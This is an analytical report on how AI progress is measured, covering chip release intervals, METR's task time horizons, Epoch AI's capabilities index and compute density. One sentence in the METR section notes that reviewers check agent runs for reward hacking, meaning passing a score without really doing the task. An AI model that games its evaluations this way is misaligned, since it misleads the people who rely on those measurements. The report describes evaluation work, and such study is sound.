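Here too the choice of products matters. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 accelerators, and counting all of them would give an interval of about a month. For the leading products in the table, the median number of months between announcements is:

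| | Up to 2022 | 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all products | 29 | 11 |
| Nvidia, new designs only | 29 | 23 |
| Google | 24 | 11 |
| AMD | – | 10 |

Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was keeping to "an annual product cadence". It launches something nearly every year, largely by releasing upgrades to existing designs between new ones. The specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* show this pattern. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same generation of links. AMD's MI325X is a similar upgrade, with the same 8-bit speed as the MI300X and a third more memory. Nvidia's GB300 is a larger step. Its chips do about 1.7 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the B200 but still use the Blackwell design.

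New Nvidia designs still arrive about every two years. The gaps between announcements since the A100 have been 22, 24 and 22 months. The gaps between first shipments seem to be shrinking, from 29 months to about 26 and then about 20. Much of that apparent change comes from the late arrival of Blackwell, the B200's generation, which lengthened the gap before it and shortened the gap after it. Nvidia had to adjust Blackwell's production in 2024 to fix a flaw that reduced the number of usable chips. The H100 and Rubin shipped 46 months apart, an average of 23 months per generation.

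### Where Rubin stands

Nvidia is shipping Rubin in volume, mainly in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Rubin chips with 36 of its Vera processors. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said that production shipments had begun in early August and that it expected Vera Rubin to supply about 20% of data-centre revenue in the following quarter. (Nvidia's financial years run ahead of the calendar.) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Vera Rubin's revenue for that quarter at $20 billion, just under 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported.

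A chip platform can be described as "in production" months before it ships. In January, S&P Global (2026) described Vera Rubin as in production, about seven months before production shipments began. In August, Nvidia still described the platform as "ramping into full production", even though racks were running at several cloud companies. Dating one generation by its production announcement and the next by its shipments would make the interval between them wrong by half a year or more.

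The largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). By 1 December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or at least 72,000 chips, according to the Korean news article *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

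In late November, the bank Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin-family units for 2026 to 1.63 million and moved expected deliveries into 2027 because of production constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nvidia's minimum of 72,000 chips a month would give only 360,000 over five months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Nvidia's is a minimum and Nomura may be counting chips at an earlier stage than finished racks.

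### What release intervals can show

Release intervals help measure how soon improvements reach users. If a developer improves its models steadily and releases the best one at regular intervals, users are on average half an interval behind. When OpenAI's median interval fell from 5.1 months to 1.6, this lag would have fallen from about 2.6 months to 0.8. If a capability doubles every seven months, getting improvements 1.8 months sooner gives users a one-time gain of about 19%.

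Chips take longer than models to reach users. The H100, the B200 and Rubin each took up to about ten months from announcement to volume shipments, and developers then need more time to install them and train models on them. A missed date on a chipmaker's roadmap can therefore be a sign of slower growth before it appears in any model's results. If the time between chip generations slips from 24 months to 30, the doubling time lengthens by a quarter unless the company uses the extra time to make a better chip, so the date and the performance need checking together.

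Nvidia has so far kept Rubin to the schedule it gave in August 2025, when it promised volume production in 2026. The next products on its roadmap are Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman, a new design, in 2028. Rumours in July 2026 suggested that Kyber NVL144, a larger rack planned for Rubin Ultra, would slip from 2027 to 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, did not address the rumours. The company said in November that its roadmap was on track, but Rubin Ultra could ship on time in a smaller rack. A count of chip releases would then show no delay, even though customers would wait another year to connect more chips through the fastest links.

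## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI can complete

Release dates do not show how much better each model is than the last. The best-known measure of that improvement is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. It later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for models released from 2023 on. By spring 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their horizons very uncertain.

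### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), after finding that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

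METR first times skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do the tasks as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successes in one, two and four hours give a length of two hours.

The AI gets the same instructions. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for reward hacking (getting a passing score without really doing the task) and for runs that failed only because the model reached its token limit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

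METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right side equals zero. The 80% horizon is the value at which it equals ln 4, or about 1.39, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

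Nguyen and Fithian point out that this calculation does not use release dates. METR uses them only afterwards, to plot the horizons over time, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, set beside those of earlier models. These two points are enough to recover the curve. From 25 minutes to 137 is 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero, so *β* is 1.39 / 2.45, or 0.565. Setting the log-odds to zero at 137 minutes then gives *α* = 4.01. The curve predicts these success rates:

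| Human time for the task | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

When a model's predicted success rate is 50% for tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely between those tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

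The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unaided. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by adding up small jobs, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Doubling times by version and starting year

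METR replaced its original task set in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different software for running the tests, which made little difference to the results. It fitted doubling times to both versions, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
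|---|---|---|
| All, from 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| Released from 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| Released from 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. In the newer version, the three doubling times correspond to growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. The first doubling time partly depends on the original version, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting those models.

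The doubling time is shorter when the fit starts in a later year, as it would be if progress were accelerating. But the fits that start in 2024 use few models, and METR gives no interval for them. On the original tasks, the interval for models from 2023 onward overlaps widely with the interval for the whole period, so the evidence for a faster trend was weaker before METR changed the tasks.

The choice of tasks can change the measured doubling time even when the models are the same. From the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes on the original tasks, doubling every 188 days. On the new tasks it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, doubling every 148 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend, though it considers them better overall.

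Other analysts also found faster growth, but their estimates differed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the fast pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers had been quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, so the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

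On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. It had used too much regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients small, which made the curves too flat. For a model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve can reach 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from February's 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours, a drop of about a quarter of a doubling, or three and a half weeks of progress at the 89-day pace. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, but a change of this size in the latest estimates would lengthen them only slightly.

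### Running out of long tasks

The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 helped for only a few months. They lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the larger task set as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few hard tasks left to tell the best models apart.

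Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals about 16 months of growth at the doubling time of 131 days. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but still concluded that her January forecast for software engineering had been much too conservative.

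In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview may well have been far ahead of earlier models, but these tasks cannot measure by how much.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also suggests that estimates at the top of the range are unreliable. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, but nearly 14 times for Opus 4.6 in February, when METR put the 80% figure at 1 hour 3 minutes. With the same 80% horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's, Opus 4.6 would have had a 50% horizon of only about 5 hours 45 minutes, so much of its apparent lead came from its flatter curve. METR fits a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single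 shared slope gave better predictions on 11 of 12 measures.

The 80% horizon can be a useful check because it falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous and better timed. If horizons double every 131 days, then on a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon did. If growth appears to slow at 50% but not at 80%, saturation is a likely explanation.

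### How saturation can look like a slowdown

Suppose a test has 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, but two are faulty and no AI can pass them. The true horizon of the best AI starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and each new model's success curve is as steep as GPT-5's. An analyst who does not know about the faulty tasks would get these average results:

| Month | True horizon | Tasks passed, of 31 | Measured horizon | Doubling time since the last reading |
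|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 14.5 | 14 hours | – |
| 8 | 64 hours | 21.9 | 47 hours | 4.5 months |
| 16 | 256 hours | 26.3 | 131 hours | 5.4 months |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 28.1 | 254 hours | 8.3 months |

The measured doubling time reaches 8.3 months while the true one stays at 4. Two faulty tasks matter little when an AI fails half the test, but they account for most of its failures once it can do nearly everything else. Scoring errors and overly tight token limits would have the same effect. METR checks for both, but any that remain matter most for the best models.

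Random error also grows near the top of the test's range. In this example, passing 29 tasks instead of 28 raises the measured horizon by 72%, so one lucky result can look like three months of progress. Such errors could make progress appear to speed up suddenly as easily as slow down.

A record can also stay flat because nobody has measured the newer models. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A flat record on such a chart is therefore evidence of a slowdown only if METR tested the later models.

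### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the skills that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work.

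The exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

That pace falls between the two recent fits from Time Horizon 1.1, which were 4.3 months for models from 2023 onward and 2.9 months for models from 2024 onward. It is not evidence of a slowdown, but it does not establish a further acceleration. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which matches the later fit from 2023, but METR's first published figure was seven months. Comparing 3.6 months with seven suggests a much larger recent change than comparing it with four, although most of the difference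 comes from the years each fit covers.

GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon also can't simply be added to the old chart, because METR changed the tasks after it measured Mythos Preview, and the uncertainty interval for Mythos Preview already included 40 hours. Taken at face value, the rise from 16 hours for Mythos Preview in April to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in the autumn implies a doubling time of between four and five months. A reliable comparison needs both models' results on the same tasks.

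The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of human performance when scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. These results provide a baseline but don't establish a trend, because a count of useful designs that starts at zero has no doubling time. If later models produce a few useful designs, that will show progress has begun, but METR will need several more measurements to estimate its pace.

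### Uncertain human times

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Human timings are scarcer for long tasks, which largely determine the horizons of the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1.

These errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertain times, few attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

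An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If that factor grew or shrank with task length, the slope would change. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who finished them faster than a typical expert would. If each true doubling of task length appeared as 0.9 of a doubling in METR's data, a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of 118. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the necessary data.

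METR thinks its human completion times probably overstate how long everyday work takes. The people it hires see each problem for the first time, as a freelancer or new employee would, while staff who know a project could do similar work faster.

### Software tasks and real work

Critics object that METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is often vague and hard to grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and business people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Its own research found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead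 of relying on an automatic score.

METR found similar exponential trends in subjects other than software, but with different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a doubling time measured on software tasks may apply to other work even though the horizon does not. The recent acceleration is less certain to carry over, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

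A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been similar to each other.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these horizons with company data on how AI performs in actual work at OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated the models' METR horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the 131-day pace. A large gap is expected given METR's warnings about clean tasks, and it would not change the doubling time if it stayed constant.

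The stronger part of Naam's objection is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated METR trend. The evidence for a growing gap is still weak, because four months covers only about one doubling at the recent pace and Naam's METR figures are converted from another index. If the gap does keep growing, METR's doubling time will overstate how quickly AI is getting better at real work.

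## Measuring capability by combined benchmark scores

METR's time horizons rest on a single set of tasks, which by spring 2026 was nearly too easy to measure the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, so that old, easy ones can distinguish between weaker models and new, hard ones between stronger models. On this index, the pace of progress almost doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.5. However, the size of a point is arbitrary, so the index can't give a doubling time for capability itself.

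### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI uses item response theory, which researchers first developed to compare students who sat different exams. The basic formula is:

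chance of success = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In the ECI, each benchmark counts as one question, and a model's average score on it replaces the chance of success.

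Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 130 and 150. Model A takes only the easier one and scores 73%, while model B takes only the harder one and scores 40%. Rearranging the formula gives *θ* = *b* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *a*, where *p* is the score. Model A's ability is therefore 130 + 0.99 / 0.1, or about 140, and model B's is 150 − 0.41 / 0.1, or about 146. B is six points ahead despite its lower score, and the formula predicts that it would score 83% on the easier benchmark.

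In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities, using models scored on more than one benchmark. If a third model scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one, the two difficulties must be about 20 points apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible pairings had scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in a later version.

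Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. The two are equally difficult on average, but a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

The benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero or the size of one point. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the point size by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

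### Revisions to the index

Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In the data behind the April 2024 finding, Epoch AI had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, with 153.3 against Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. An early 2026 revision also changed the method to use each model's best result across different settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*.

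According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry made a bigger revision on 4 November 2026, when they moved the index to a Bayesian model. The original method estimated the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores. The new one produces thousands of plausible sets. A model's published score is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. Each set includes every model, so an analyst can count how often one model beats another across the sets, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. The intervals are relative to the two anchor models, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition.

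The Bayesian model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%, but a small error there changes the ability estimate more because the curve is flat. For example, if results on ARC-AGI are typically off by 10 percentage points when a model scores 50%, that result alone gives the model's ability to within about 2 index points. At a score of 99%, the typical error is 2 percentage points, but it corresponds to nearly 10 index points. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

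Scores from before and after this revision should not be combined in one trend. Both versions set GPT-5 at 150, but a newer model's score above 150 depends on the estimated slopes and difficulties of the hardest benchmarks, and a new method can change those estimates.

### The April 2024 break

The change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year is estimated from only 17 record-setting models. To see the slower period better, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, but it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. Errors of that size at the start of the series could make the estimated early slope too steep or too shallow.

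Epoch AI's later fit suggests that these early scores did not create the speed-up. It starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and still shows reasoning models improving by 14 points a year, against 6 for other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also dates the break to April 2024. It estimates the speed-up at 1.95 times, just under the paper's preset threshold of 2 for reporting an acceleration. This check is not fully independent, because the paper uses the same collection of benchmark results.

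The scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lie close to a straight line. The index therefore shows that progress sped up once and then stayed roughly steady through June 2026.

The 84 days without a new record in the summer of 2026 were not unusual. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, and no later model had beaten it by 1 September, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points. The trend line had risen to about 165 by then. There had also been gaps of 96 and 104 days between September 2024 and March 2025, and the trend continued after both.

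### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked whether the acceleration also appeared outside its own index. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a maths index, which applied item response theory to individual questions from several maths benchmarks;
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2.

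It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is time in years, and the other letters are values estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *m* + *nt* | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with an optional break | Slope may change once, if the BIC favours it | At most one change of pace |
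| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *m* + *t*(*n* + *r* ln *t*) | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *m* + *nt* + *rt*² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *m* + *n*(*t* + *s*)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Pace keeps rising, faster for larger *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *m* + *n*e^(*rt*) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *m* + *n* / (*s* − *t*) | Score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

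Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of the time horizons, so if the logarithms grew exponentially, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of results. For the ECI, the first of these predictions used data up to June 2024. To check how easily the ranking changed, Epoch AI reran the comparison, leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the data for the daily series. Any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

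The ECI, time horizons and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best overall, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep steepening fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Fitting two lines benefits somewhat from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that reasoning models would need their own line. "Reasoning" is also a loose label. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per question, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The fit can't separate the effects of these changes.

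A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best, so the benchmark showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

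All three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, which developers had deliberately targeted, so Epoch AI's caution about work that is harder to check applies to all of them. They also overlap, because the ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the maths index. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated tests.

### The scores of November 2026

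On the revised index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score 174, which Epoch AI notes is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This could be the start of another acceleration, but two models released in the same month are too few to distinguish an acceleration from a one-off jump. Their scores can't be directly compared with Fable 5's 162.5, which comes from a different version of the index. A fair estimate would require the older models' scores on the revised index, and preferably a few more releases.

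In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two to three months if the acceleration affected all models and the data were only moderately noisy. The method also reports many false accelerations, so an early signal would still need confirmation.

High scores are also harder to measure precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to estimate how precisely a single benchmark result places a model on it. A score of 50% on the hardest private FrontierMath problems would put a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. For a model at around 174, this benchmark therefore gives an estimate several times less precise than it did for the models of mid-2026.

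A top score on the index doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested these two models and four others on real tasks from its own work, and none of the six met its standard for employees.

Reducing many skills to one number also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and lower on one that involves identifying places from images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits ability into four parts and estimates that leading models reached the level of a skilled human generalist at agentic tasks in about summer 2026, while human experts were still ahead in fluid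 intelligence.

### Why "capability doubled" has no fixed meaning

On the scale first used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 46% higher. On the public index they score 130 and 150, a difference of 15%. Neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is, because the zero point on each scale is arbitrary, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C because the zero point of Celsius is arbitrary.

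*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that even the slopes and turning points of benchmark trends mean little unless the scores have natural units. Whoever assembles a benchmark decides how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, and so how much each stage of progress counts. The post argues that combining benchmarks probably doesn't solve this, because they tend to share the same biases. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones.

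In the ECI, the size of a point also depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. The formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%, on every benchmark. An analyst could replace *θ* with a quantity that doubles whenever *θ* rises by five points, and adjust the curves to match. Steady progress on the old scale would then be exponential growth on the new one. Every predicted score would stay the same, so benchmark results cannot show which scale is right.

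METR's time horizon is nearly such a rescaled index. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling every 7.2 months, and 14 points a year is one every 4.3 months. These are close to the doubling times METR found, partly because the conversion comes from METR's data. Much the same improvement therefore looks steady on a chart of the ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons.

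The two measures might also share an error. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.2, so that a gain of 5 points in ability takes a model from 50% to 73%. If the fitted slope is only 0.1, the same rise in score will look like a gain of 10 points, and progress will seem twice as fast as it is. The original method penalised large values, which may have made it underestimate steep slopes. Overlap between benchmarks limits these errors, but less for models that score near the maximum on the older tests.

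This worry is more than theoretical because more than half of the benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came out in April 2024 or later, and many of those test multi-step reasoning or coding. METR's task set has a similar change, from very short single-step tasks to longer tasks with many steps. If the newer or longer tasks separate models more sharply than the fitted curves allow, both measures could show a false acceleration as models moved on to them. WeirdML V2, a single test with no such change, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

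Epoch AI accepts that the absolute slope of the index is meaningless, but maintains that a change in slope still shows faster or slower progress. This holds mathematically for a sudden change. Ability is the same just before and just after the break, so any smooth change of scale multiplies the slope on both sides by the same factor. If the pace jumps by a factor of 1.9 on one scale, it jumps by 1.9 on every such scale. A gradual speed-up, however, could become a straight line on a different scale. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the break is 17 months wide, so the data do not clearly show whether the change was sudden or gradual. The argument also fails if the scale itself changed because newer benchmarks behave differently.

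Better evidence for the index is that it predicts results on other tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the relationship on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index draws on far more varied data than time horizons do, because to raise its score a model has to improve on several benchmarks that are hard for other models.

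The ranking of models with clearly different scores therefore remains largely reliable despite the objection. Progress in maths and programming probably also sped up around 2024, but the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of scale and benchmarks. Refitting the index with only benchmarks that existed before 2024 would help test the shared-error explanation. The main weakness of this test is that the best models now get nearly everything right on many of those benchmarks.

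## Measuring compute density: chips, watts and racks

Compute density, unlike a benchmark score, has a natural unit, so its doubling time is well defined once the analyst fixes the number precision. Whether the doubling time is getting shorter depends on that precision. Between the A100 in 2020 and Rubin in 2026, the doubling time for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chips rose with each generation, from about 13 months to 20 and then 27, but the doubling time for their 8-bit speed nearly halved in the latest generation. Speed per watt follows the same pattern. Speed per rack has grown largely because racks hold more chips and draw more power.

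### Four definitions

Compute density can mean operations per second for each:

- chip, meaning the package that a buyer installs and counts as one unit;
- square millimetre of silicon, which shows how much arithmetic engineers fit into a given area;
- watt, which matters most where electricity is scarce;
- rack, which matters where floor space is scarce or a job needs many closely linked chips.

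A designer can raise one of these measures without raising the others. The machines that print chips can make a die, a single piece of silicon, no larger than 858 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The A100 and H100 each use one die close to that limit, while the B200 and Rubin join two in one package. If a company puts two copies of an old die in a new package, speed per chip doubles, but speed per square millimetre and per watt stay the same. Speed per rack doubles only if the rack holds as many packages as before and the data centre can power and cool them.

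Chipmakers' specifications give peak speeds. Epoch AI estimates that AI training typically uses 20% to 70% of the peak, so doubling a chip's peak speed doubles its actual training speed only if that share stays the same.

### The long-run baseline

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit speed per chip had grown by 36% a year. A later report, which R&D World summarised, put the doubling time at 1.9 years. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026), is growth of about 1.6 times a year since 2015, or a doubling every year and a half.

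The apparent acceleration across these three figures may come from differences in what they measure. Epoch AI does not state the numerical precision used for the newest figure, and it presents 1.6 as the average since 2015, not as a recent change. If the calculation uses lower precision for newer chips, that could explain much of the difference.

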